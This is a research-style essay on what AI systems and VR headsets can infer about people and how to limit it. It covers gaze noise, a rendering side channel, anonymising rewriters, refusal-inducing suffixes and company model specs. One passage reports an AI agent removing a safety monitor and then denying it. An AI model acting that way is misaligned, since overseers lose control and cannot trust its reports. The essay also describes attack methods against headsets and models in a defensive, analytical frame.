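The noise has to be large enough to hide the biggest difference one person could make to the result. The 2018 study estimated that people's eyes rest on one spot for between 0.11 and 2.75 seconds. In an average over 1,000 people, one person can change the result by at most 0.0026 seconds, so a standard method with ε = 0.1 would add about 0.026 seconds of noise. If the database contained only Alice, the same guarantee would need about 26 seconds of noise, which would make her result useless. Differential privacy is therefore much better suited to statistics about many people than to a service that adapts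 to one person.

Repeated answers also weaken the guarantee, because their values of ε add up. If a headset released 60 answers about one person, each with ε = 0.1, the total would be 6 and the limit would rise from 1.1 to about 400. *Differential Privacy for Eye-Tracking Data* (2019) applies the method to heatmaps of where people looked, and warns that data on how the eyes move over time would reveal much more.

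Noise can still be useful in practice. In the 2018 study, 20 people read a comic, a newspaper and a textbook in virtual reality. With noise added, programs could no longer infer the readers' gender or identity but could still classify the type of document. In *Privacy Enhancement for Gaze Data Using a Noise-Infused Autoencoder*, Aziz and Komogortsev (2025) try to preserve more of the useful signal. Their program compresses short stretches of gaze data, adds noise to the compressed version and reconstructs a realistic eye movement from it. They report that people were identified much less often, while predictions of the next gaze point remained almost as accurate.

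### Gaze recovered from a headset's workload

Even if a headset hides gaze from apps, foveated rendering may reveal it, because this technique uses more computing power to draw the area where the user is looking. Maynard and colleagues built an app that sweeps an invisible, slow-to-draw object across the user's view. Each frame takes slightly longer to draw when the object passes the spot where the user is looking, so the app can locate the gaze by recording the object's position and the drawing time. A horizontal sweep and a vertical one together give a point on the screen.

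On the Quest Pro, the attack recovered one gaze point per second, with average errors of 4.4° horizontally and 2.9° vertically, compared with the 2° or 3° typical of headset eye trackers. Participants didn't report noticing any change in the picture. One point per second is probably too slow to capture the fine movements that help to identify people, but it could show which advert or face someone keeps looking at. The researchers didn't try to profile anyone from the recovered gaze. They also didn't test the Vision Pro, which meets both conditions for the attack because it uses gaze for rendering and lets apps measure performance.

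The researchers also built a detector that recognised the sweeps almost perfectly (F1 score 0.99), but an attacker could vary the sweeps to avoid it. Capping the frame rate would hide one measure of the workload, but an app could still use the time the graphics chip takes to draw each frame. To close the leak completely, a headset maker would have to protect everything an app can measure that changes with gaze.

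Data about the rest of the body can also identify people. Aziz and Komogortsev (2024), in *Exploiting the Uncoordinated Privacy Protections of Eye Tracking and VR Motion Data*, tested a program on 38 people who explored virtual scenes. It identified them from gaze 62.5% of the time, and smoothing the gaze data reduced this to 10%. When the program also received unprotected head positions, it was right 70% of the time. Even with protection applied to gaze, head and hands, it was right 41% of the time, largely because the method used for hand movements didn't work. The sample was small and the results varied widely, but the main finding is plausible because head position roughly indicates height.

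### Rewriting text before sending it

People can also run their text through a rewriting tool before they post it or send it to a company. Masking names and places removes only the obvious clues. *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial masking tool, which cut correct guesses about location from 59% to 10%, but those about education only from 77% to 64%.

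A tool called IntentAnony removes details that the writer's purpose doesn't require. Suppose a woman asks for advice about a knee she hurt while playing football for a club in Leeds. The injury and the sport matter to the answer, but the city doesn't. The tool uses a language model to identify the purpose of the text and list the clues to each personal attribute. It then limits how much the text may reveal about each attribute, and rewrites or removes unnecessary clues.

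The table compares it with an earlier rewriting method that ignores the writer's purpose. PersonalReddit and SynthPAI are collections of Reddit-style text. Usefulness scores range from 0 to 1.

| Texts and tool | Correct guesses before | Correct guesses after | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalReddit, IntentAnony | 65.0% | 35.3% | 0.92 |
| PersonalReddit, earlier method | 65.0% | 36.5% | 0.79 |
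| SynthPAI, IntentAnony | 60.7% | 41.0% | 0.92 |
| SynthPAI, earlier method | 60.7% | 33.4% | 0.72 |

IntentAnony preserved more of the text than the earlier method, but on SynthPAI it protected people less well. The usefulness score also exaggerates IntentAnony's advantage, because two-thirds of it measures how many of the original words and phrases remain. On the remaining third, which covers meaning, readability and avoiding invented details, IntentAnony scored 0.99 on PersonalReddit and the earlier method 0.94.

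Yan and colleagues used a different approach in February 2026. Their tool finds the words that contribute most to a model's guess, has a model explain the guess step by step, and rewrites the text to break that reasoning. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 71% to 28%, and the rewritten texts scored 87% for usefulness.

Neither tool hid income well. In a test with a smaller model, Yan and colleagues' tool cut correct guesses from 74% to 7% for location, but only from 51% to 41% for income. IntentAnony didn't reduce correct income guesses on PersonalReddit (74% before and 75% after). A model that has only a few income bands to choose from can often guess correctly from weak clues, such as those someone's job, rent and holidays may provide.

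### Models that decline to profile people

Developers could train a model to refuse to work out a stranger's age, income or religion, much as they train models to refuse to help make a bomb. According to Yan and colleagues, ordinary profiling requests don't trigger such refusals. The training would be difficult because many acceptable requests resemble harmful ones. For example, a historian asking where the writer of an old letter probably lived is making much the same request as a stalker asking about the writer of a recent post.

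Yan and colleagues also built a program that searches for a short string of text that writers can add to the end of a post to make a model begin its answer with a refusal such as "I cannot". Together with rewriting, this cut the share of correct guesses by several open models from around 50% to below 5%. If the attacker guessed at random after each refusal, about 13% to 16% of the guesses would still be right.

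The program needs a model's internal probabilities to find the string, so the researchers couldn't optimise it for GPT-4o or Gemini. Strings found for one open model often worked on others. Qwen2.5 could start with a refusal and then guess anyway, so for that model the researchers used a string that steered it towards a wrong answer. The wrong answer hides the truth but could leave the writer with a false profile. Anyone who noticed the odd string could delete it before asking the model.

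A refusal by one model doesn't stop anyone from using another. Llama 2, an open model from 2023, guessed 54% of attributes correctly in the same tests. People who have downloaded it can run it on their own computers, and no company can add a refusal to those copies or ban their users. Refusals by the most popular chatbots would still make casual snooping harder and force anyone who wants to profile thousands of people to set up their own model.

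A model can also decline to state a fact but still reveal it through its behaviour, as the assistants did when they requested low-salt meals for their users.

### Keeping the profile on the user's device

An assistant that runs entirely on a phone doesn't have to send its user's profile to anyone. But phones can run only small models, which usually give worse answers. In *Improving User Privacy in Personalized Generation*, Salemi and Zamani (2026) tested a compromise that splits the work between a large model on a company's server and a small one on the user's device.

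The server model receives the question but not the profile, and drafts ten tokens (words or parts of words) at a time. The device model, which has the profile, checks each token in turn. If it assigns a token less than a twentieth of the probability of its own first choice, it substitutes that choice and discards the rest of the draft. A filter then removes details that appear in the profile, such as email addresses and phone numbers, before the corrected text goes back to the server model, which continues from there.

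The researchers scored, from 0 to 1, how well the answers met each person's needs. They also had another model guess one fact about each user, such as occupation or religion, from five options. That model used only what the server had received or produced.

| Set-up | Answer quality | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Small model on the device, with the profile | 0.40 | 20% (chance) |
| Large model on the server, question only | 0.42 | 55% |
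| Split between the two | 0.46 | 58.5% |
| Large model on the server, with the profile | 0.49 | 100% |

The split recovered more than half of the quality lost by withholding the profile, while revealing little more than the question alone did. The privacy test used 200 questions, so the gap between 55% and 58.5% is only seven correct guesses. The test also treated each question separately, but months of corrections from one device might reveal more.

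The device model wrote only 9% of the final text, but an answer took 24 seconds on average. The method also needs a server that can continue from a corrected draft, which the GPT and Gemini services didn't allow at the time of the tests.

### Deleting data and correcting inferences

Deleting data quickly limits what a company can infer later, and what a thief or a court can obtain. How quickly the data must be deleted depends on the inference. A system that infers someone's long-term goals needs days of screenshots, so daily deletion would make those goals much harder to infer. Other inferences, such as someone's identity from gaze, need so little data that even quick deletion could come too late. Deleting the raw data also achieves little if the company keeps its conclusions.

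Users usually can't check whether a company has deleted their data. Aziz and Komogortsev cite an analysis of 140 popular virtual reality apps, in which 70% of data transmissions were inconsistent with the app's own privacy policy. Processing on the device is easier to trust, because an outside expert can check what the device sends.

A page that lists what an assistant has inferred would let users correct mistakes, as the participants who used Tempo could. It would help the woman in Lahore whom a model had recorded as an American man. But corrections also make a profile more accurate, and so more useful to an advertiser. A user who wants less inference needs a way to delete an entry and stop the system from inferring it again, which means also deleting the evidence it was inferred from.

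### When the task needs the private fact

In Salemi and Zamani's test, the question alone was enough to guess the user's attribute 55% of the time. Rewording the questions before sending them left the guesses about as accurate as before. The meaning of the question revealed the attribute, and the server needed that meaning to answer.

Someone who asks how to keep insulin cool on a long flight can't get useful advice without revealing that she, or someone close to her, probably has diabetes. A tool can remove her name, city and flight date from the question, but if it also removes the insulin, the answer won't help her. Similarly, a reading assistant that uses eye movements to find the passages someone doesn't understand can't work without revealing what she finds difficult.

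In these cases, a filter can't remove the private information, because the company needs that same information to do what the user asked. Any protection has to come from limits on what else the company does with it. For example, the company could answer the question about insulin without passing the likely diagnosis to an insurer.

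## Where should an AI system stop inferring about the person it serves?

An assistant helping someone fly with insulin needs to know about the insulin, but it doesn't need to work out whether she is short of money or unhappy at home. Her messages might let it infer all three. There are good arguments both for assistants inferring more about their users than they do now and for inferring less.

### The case for inferring more

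People rarely spell out everything they want. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, gives the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop" (OpenAI, 2025). The words allow that reading, but hardly anyone would mean it. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announced the version of 29 October 2026, argues that models need to understand people's intentions and values because instructions can't cover every situation.

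Behaviour can mislead as badly as words. Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2024) call this *The Inversion Problem*. A recommendation program predicts clicks, but its designers want to learn what people like. People also click out of habit or boredom, so even a program that predicts clicks perfectly may recommend videos that people later wish they hadn't watched. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that designers should work backwards from behaviour to the mental state behind it, using what psychologists know about habit and fatigue. Zhao and colleagues apply this argument to a student who has ChatGPT do her homework although she wants to master the subject. A program that only predicts her behaviour will offer to do the next assignment too. If it inferred that she wanted to learn but had taken on too much, it could set aside study time in her calendar.

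This is a convincing criticism of counting clicks, but the remedy is hard to test, because nobody can look up what the student really wanted. It could also be misused, since a shop that can tell impulse from considered preference could time its offers for when a customer is most impulsive.

Another argument for inference comes from assistance games, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). In these games, a person and a machine receive the same reward, which depends on what the person wants. Only the person knows what that is at the start, and the machine learns about it from her behaviour. Stuart Russell argues in *Human Compatible* (2019) that a machine is safer if it is uncertain about what people want, because it then has a reason to let them correct it.

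In an invented example, an assistant that pays bills estimates a 90% chance that its user wants to pay an £8,000 invoice. Paying it is worth 10 points to her if she wants to and minus 200 if she doesn't. Answering a question is worth minus 1 point to her.

- Pay at once: 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 = −11
- Do nothing: 0
- Ask, then do what she says: 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8

Asking beats paying at once whenever:

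chance that the guess is wrong × loss if it is wrong > cost of asking

Here, the system should ask the person whenever the chance of a mistake is above 0.5%. A system that was certain of its guess would not ask, even if the guess was wrong.

The calculation assumes that she knows what is good for her and answers on that basis. If a fraudster has convinced her that the invoice is real, she will say yes. It also assumes that the machine has no goal except hers, which is doubtful when a company owns it. And a machine that learns from behaviour benefits from every extra observation. The theory can include privacy among her preferences, but the machine may have to observe her for a while to learn how much privacy she wants.

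### The case for restraint

Anyone who holds an accurate record of what a person fears or can't resist has power over her, even if they never use it. An employee who knows that her manager can look up when she feels discouraged has a reason to hide the feeling, even if he never looks.

People also need somewhere to think without consequences. Someone may type an angry message and delete it, or ask a chatbot about divorce without planning one. In both cases she has kept a thought from the people it concerns. If the software records that she is angry or that her marriage is failing, it stores a passing thought as a fact about her, and others might find it.

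A wrong guess stored in an AI system's memory can last as long as a right one. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Zannettou, 2026) analysed 2,050 entries from the ChatGPT memories of 80 people. The system had created 96% of the entries without being asked, and 52% contained psychological insights about the user. While 84% were directly grounded in what the user had written, about 330 entries were not. A mistaken entry can influence many later answers, and the user may never realise why the answers changed.

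Finally, the assistant's owner and its user may want different things. A lawyer who learns a client's weaknesses has a professional duty not to exploit them, but a chatbot company may earn more when its users stay longer or buy what it advertises. Some companion apps already try to make users feel guilty when they say goodbye.

### Privacy norms for facts that nobody shared

Contextual integrity offers a way to judge particular cases. Nissenbaum describes a flow of information by five features: the person the information is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the terms on which it is shared. A doctor who sends records to the patient's employer instead of a specialist has changed only the recipient, but has violated the patient's privacy.

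Inferences fit this scheme awkwardly because nobody sends them. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who asks a language model to help her write a sick leave request to her manager. The model could infer her role at work, how she gets on with her manager, and something about her health, though she chose to send only the request. A company might therefore say that Alice shared no private information, since its own software made the inferences.

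That defence is weak because Alice cares who learns about her health. A better test is to imagine that she had stated the inferred fact herself, then ask whether the norms of the setting would let this recipient have it for this purpose. It would be reasonable for an assistant writing her sick note, but not an advertiser, to know that she is ill. This test is stricter than asking whether she agreed to share her messages, because one message can support many conclusions.

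The weakness of Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity is that it relies on norms, and those for AI assistants are only a few years old and companies can shape them. If every assistant profiled its users, people might come to expect it. Nissenbaum answers that a norm must also serve the purposes of its setting, so a practice that frightened patients away from doctors would be wrong however common it became. This test works well for medicine, which has a clear purpose, but is harder to apply to an assistant that someone uses as both a secretary and a confidant.

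### What users accept

Monteiro and colleagues studied 18 regular ChatGPT users in the US. The participants gave their chat histories to a program adapted from Shaikh and colleagues' general user model. The program made statements about each person and linked each statement to the messages it was based on. Each participant then rated up to 12 statements. Participants had picked half of these because the statements stood out to them, and the program picked the rest from those it scored as most sensitive.

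The 18 participants were mostly curious rather than upset. They rated 77% of the 215 statements as accurate, and their comfort averaged 4.0 out of 5. But 14 of them were uncomfortable with at least one statement, and the worst reactions were to statements that were both intrusive and unexpected.

| Participants' rating of the inference | Number | Average comfort |
|---|---|---|
| Neither intrusive nor surprising | 82 | 4.82 |
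| Intrusive but not surprising | 12 | 3.17 |
| Intrusive and surprising | 23 | 1.74 |

When the program inferred that one woman might be socially isolated, she said, "Oh, my God, it knows." She didn't dispute the inference, but she hadn't expected that anyone could draw it from her conversations.

Participants were uncomfortable with 22 statements that they considered inaccurate, but also with 15 that they considered accurate, including one about legal records connected with gender identity. They also saw no use in the system knowing 23 of the 166 accurate statements. For instance, one participant who used ChatGPT mainly for work didn't think it needed to remember anything about family.

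Many mistakes came from treating the content of a task as information about the person doing it. When someone pasted in a job advert, the program recorded a detail from it as a fact about that person. It also inferred an interest in acting from a participant's brainstorming for a business course.

In a study by Monteiro and colleagues, people's comfort with an inference depended heavily on who would use it. Comfort averaged 3.75 when the AI company would use it to improve its conversations, 2.58 for advertisers and 2.34 for outside tools that act on the user's behalf. Inferences about relationships made people less comfortable than inferences about interests, whoever the recipient was. People wanted to correct false inferences, restrict the use of true ones, and let those tied to a single task expire. Some wanted the company to ask before sending anything to a third party, though the researchers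 warn that approving every action could become a burden.

The public is probably less relaxed than these averages suggest, because the participants were mostly young, knew AI well and had already chosen to use ChatGPT. The study also paired each recipient with only one purpose, so it can't show whether people objected to advertisers as recipients or to advertising as a purpose.

*Through Their Eyes* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found much more fear in interviews with 17 people in China, mostly students, about what AI models could infer from videos posted on social media. Fourteen mentioned location, and one was "dumbfounded" when a model identified the street from a photo of a pigeon. Eight worried that strangers could identify and harass them. One participant feared that a video filmed near a landmark would get them labelled with the wrong ethnicity and religion, but also thought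 a wrong guess about location could protect their privacy.

Ten of the 17 participants already limited what they filmed or posted. Ten wanted platforms or editing software to protect them automatically, for example by warning them about revealing details before they published a video. Others asked for an incognito mode, or for the model to delete their data once it had finished. Participants were more willing to share facts that a service obviously needed. One would tell a shopping app her height and weight so that it could suggest clothes.

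The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Monteiro and colleagues showed people actual inferences and asked mostly about companies, while Zhang and colleagues asked people to think about risks, including stalkers. In both, much of the worry was about what other people would do with the information. Neither sample is large or varied enough to show what most people would accept. People can also accept something because they see no alternative. One of the Chinese participants said that hiding everything in a video of several minutes was so difficult that many people give up some privacy.

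### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

Anthropic and OpenAI both want their models to look beyond the literal request without taking over the user's decisions. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to interpret instructions "neither too literally nor too liberally" and to pay attention to underlying goals. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a similar passage from the October 2026 Spec, in which OpenAI warns that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" puts its own judgement in place of the person's. The model can point out that a user might regret sending an angry email, but it shouldn't act as if she has already made the decision it predicts.

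OpenAI said in the 2025 Spec that it would not allow the use of its models for manipulation or for "undermining human autonomy". Anthropic's constitution says that if Claude is influencing someone in a way that it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. It also says that Claude shouldn't try to maximise engagement or reliance, and should be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about us is. OpenAI's 2025 Spec discourages language that could isolate users or make them emotionally dependent on the model, and the 2026 version criticises models that aim for "immediate approval".

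Both companies also make general commitments to privacy. Anthropic includes freedom from undue surveillance among the values Claude should weigh, and tells Claude not to help businesses collect users' data illegally. But a commitment to privacy doesn't determine what a model may conclude from a conversation it is allowed to read.

The October 2026 Spec deals with that question most directly. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German trade report, it tells the model to:

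- distinguish what the user said from what the model inferred
- avoid using personal context "merely because it is available"
- avoid treating a single request as a lasting preference
- state its assumption or ask when something is unclear, sensitive or costly to get wrong
- answer questions about how it used personal context fully and correctly

The Spec also refers to contextual integrity by name. If a user has told the model that she is pregnant, it must not reveal this in a message it writes to her colleagues. An inferred preference can't override a user's explicit instruction. The 2025 version already let a user's history override the weakest default rules, so inferences could change how a model behaved without the user asking.

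Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should adjust its behaviour if there are signs that a user is a child, but shouldn't make unfounded assumptions about age from inconclusive evidence. The constitution has no comparable general rule about which inferences Claude may draw about adults or how long it may remember those inferences.

These documents also leave a large gap because they cover only how a model should behave, not what a company's other software may infer from the same conversations, for example to choose adverts. Choosing adverts was one of the uses that made Monteiro and colleagues' participants least comfortable. Other company policies may limit such inferences, but a user can't conclude from a well-behaved chatbot that nobody is profiling her.

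There is little evidence on how well models follow these rules. OpenAI says its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). In a test by Huang and colleagues, which they didn't design to check compliance, models from both companies wrote messages from which a reader could sometimes guess a private fact about the sender, even when the models were told not to overshare.

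The examples in the Spec may also be too easy. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new ones have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Nearly everyone would agree that an assistant shouldn't announce a user's pregnancy to colleagues. The right response is less clear when a colleague proposes a conference in the week the baby is due, because even an unexplained refusal may prompt questions.

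### Five limits and two test cases

The arguments so far suggest five possible limits on an assistant:

- Infer only what the task needs.
- Ask when a guess is sensitive or uncertain.
- Don't keep the guess or pass it on.
- Never use it against the person's interests.
- Be ready to say what was inferred.

Two invented cases show how they would work. In one, a woman asks the assistant in her banking app to pay a builder £8,000. She waits 40 seconds on the confirmation screen, and twice moves the cursor to the button and away again. She may be checking the account number, wondering whether she can afford it, or listening to a fraudster on the phone. In the other, a man asks a chatbot to shorten an email to his manager. He adds that he hasn't slept for days and that nobody would notice if he stopped turning up.

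An AI system could be limited to inferring only what its task requires. To make the payment, the assistant needs to know whether the woman still wants to pay and whether it has the right account. It doesn't need to estimate her savings or how anxious she is by nature. Shortening the man's email requires no inference about his mood, so under a strict reading of the limit, the chatbot would make the edit and ignore his remark. That would be a bad rule, so the limit needs an exception for signs of serious harm to the user, which would also cover the possible fraud. The limit can restrict what designers ask a language model to estimate, record or act on, though the model will still pick up clues as it reads.

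Under the assistance game's formula, the assistant should ask in both cases, because a mistake could be very harmful. The wording matters, though. "Can you afford this?" reveals the assistant's guess and may insult someone who was only checking a number. "Would you like to check the builder's details before you pay?" is useful whether she doubts the number or the builder, and she doesn't have to explain herself. KIberblick reports a similar example from OpenAI's Spec, in which an agent that pays bills automatically should check with the user if the bank details have changed. The chatbot can ask the man what he meant and tell him where to find help, without telling him that he seems depressed.

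**Keeping and sharing.** Once the woman has paid or cancelled, the assistant no longer needs to remember that she hesitated. The bank's fraud team might have a good reason to see the pause that day, but its lending team doesn't. The man's case is less clear. If the chatbot saves "seems depressed", the label could affect its answers long after he has recovered. If it saves nothing and he says something similar every night for a week, it may miss that he is getting worse. It could offer to remember the conversation for a few days and let him decide. Whether the company should ever tell anyone else depends on how specific and credible the danger is.

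**The person's interests.** A bank could treat the woman's pause as a cue to offer her a loan, and a shop could respond to it with a countdown clock. A companion app could use the man's loneliness to keep him talking at three in the morning. This limit forbids all three if they harm the user, but the companies might claim that the loan was helpful or that the man needed someone to talk to. Under Anthropic's disclosure test, the bank should be willing to write "We offered you this loan because you hesitated" next to the offer. If it expects that to make the woman angry, it probably shouldn't make the offer.

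**Saying what was inferred.** If the woman asks why the assistant interrupted her, it can say that she paused for a long time before a large payment. It can tell the man which remark prompted its question. It shouldn't volunteer a "73% risk of depression", which would sound like a diagnosis. The model's own explanation isn't always reliable. Constantin reports that, the week before the October 2026 update, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it. A record of what the software stored and did is better evidence than the model's account. In Monteiro and colleagues' study, links to the original messages helped people decide what to correct and what to restrict.

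### Where the limits conflict

Deleting guesses quickly makes them harder to explain later. If the bank deletes its record of the pause, the woman can't prove that the pause triggered the loan offer. The bank could keep the record for a few weeks in a form that only she can open. That would protect her from the lending team, but perhaps not from a controlling partner who knows her passcode. For the most sensitive guesses, such as those about health or sexuality, early deletion may be worth the loss of evidence. If a guess affected a price or a loan, the bank should keep it long enough for her to challenge it.

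Even a request not to infer something can create a record of it. If a user tells her assistant never to mention her pregnancy, it has to store either the instruction or the fact. A broader instruction, such as "don't bring up health in messages to other people", would reveal less, but it could also suppress something she wanted to mention.

Asking the woman about the payment won't protect her if a fraudster is telling her what to say, because she will confirm that everything is fine. Blocking the payment would replace her decision with the assistant's guess, which may be wrong. A warning that describes the scam is easier to justify, as is a short delay that she has agreed to in advance for large payments to new accounts. Both give her time to think without requiring the assistant to decide what she really wants.

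A more fundamental objection is that these limits favour people who can explain what they need. Zhao and colleagues point out that people often struggle to put their needs into words even when asked. An assistant that waits for clear instructions might fail an overworked student or a man who mentions his despair only in passing, though both may need help more than most people.

But an assistant can still notice a problem under these limits, which mostly govern what it does next. It can also offer help that the person is free to refuse. The student can ignore a suggestion to set aside study time, and if she accepts it, she confirms the assistant's guess herself. This argument is weaker for someone with dementia, who may not be able to judge the offer. Such a person should ideally set the limits while still able to, with help from family or a doctor.

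Outsiders can help enforce these limits by testing what a company's software does, even though they can't see what it infers, much as they could test for individual pricing. If a bank made more loan offers to customers who hesitated over a payment than to otherwise identical customers, it would have to explain why. Such a test wouldn't detect a guess that the bank had stored but not yet used, so an inspector would also need access to its records.
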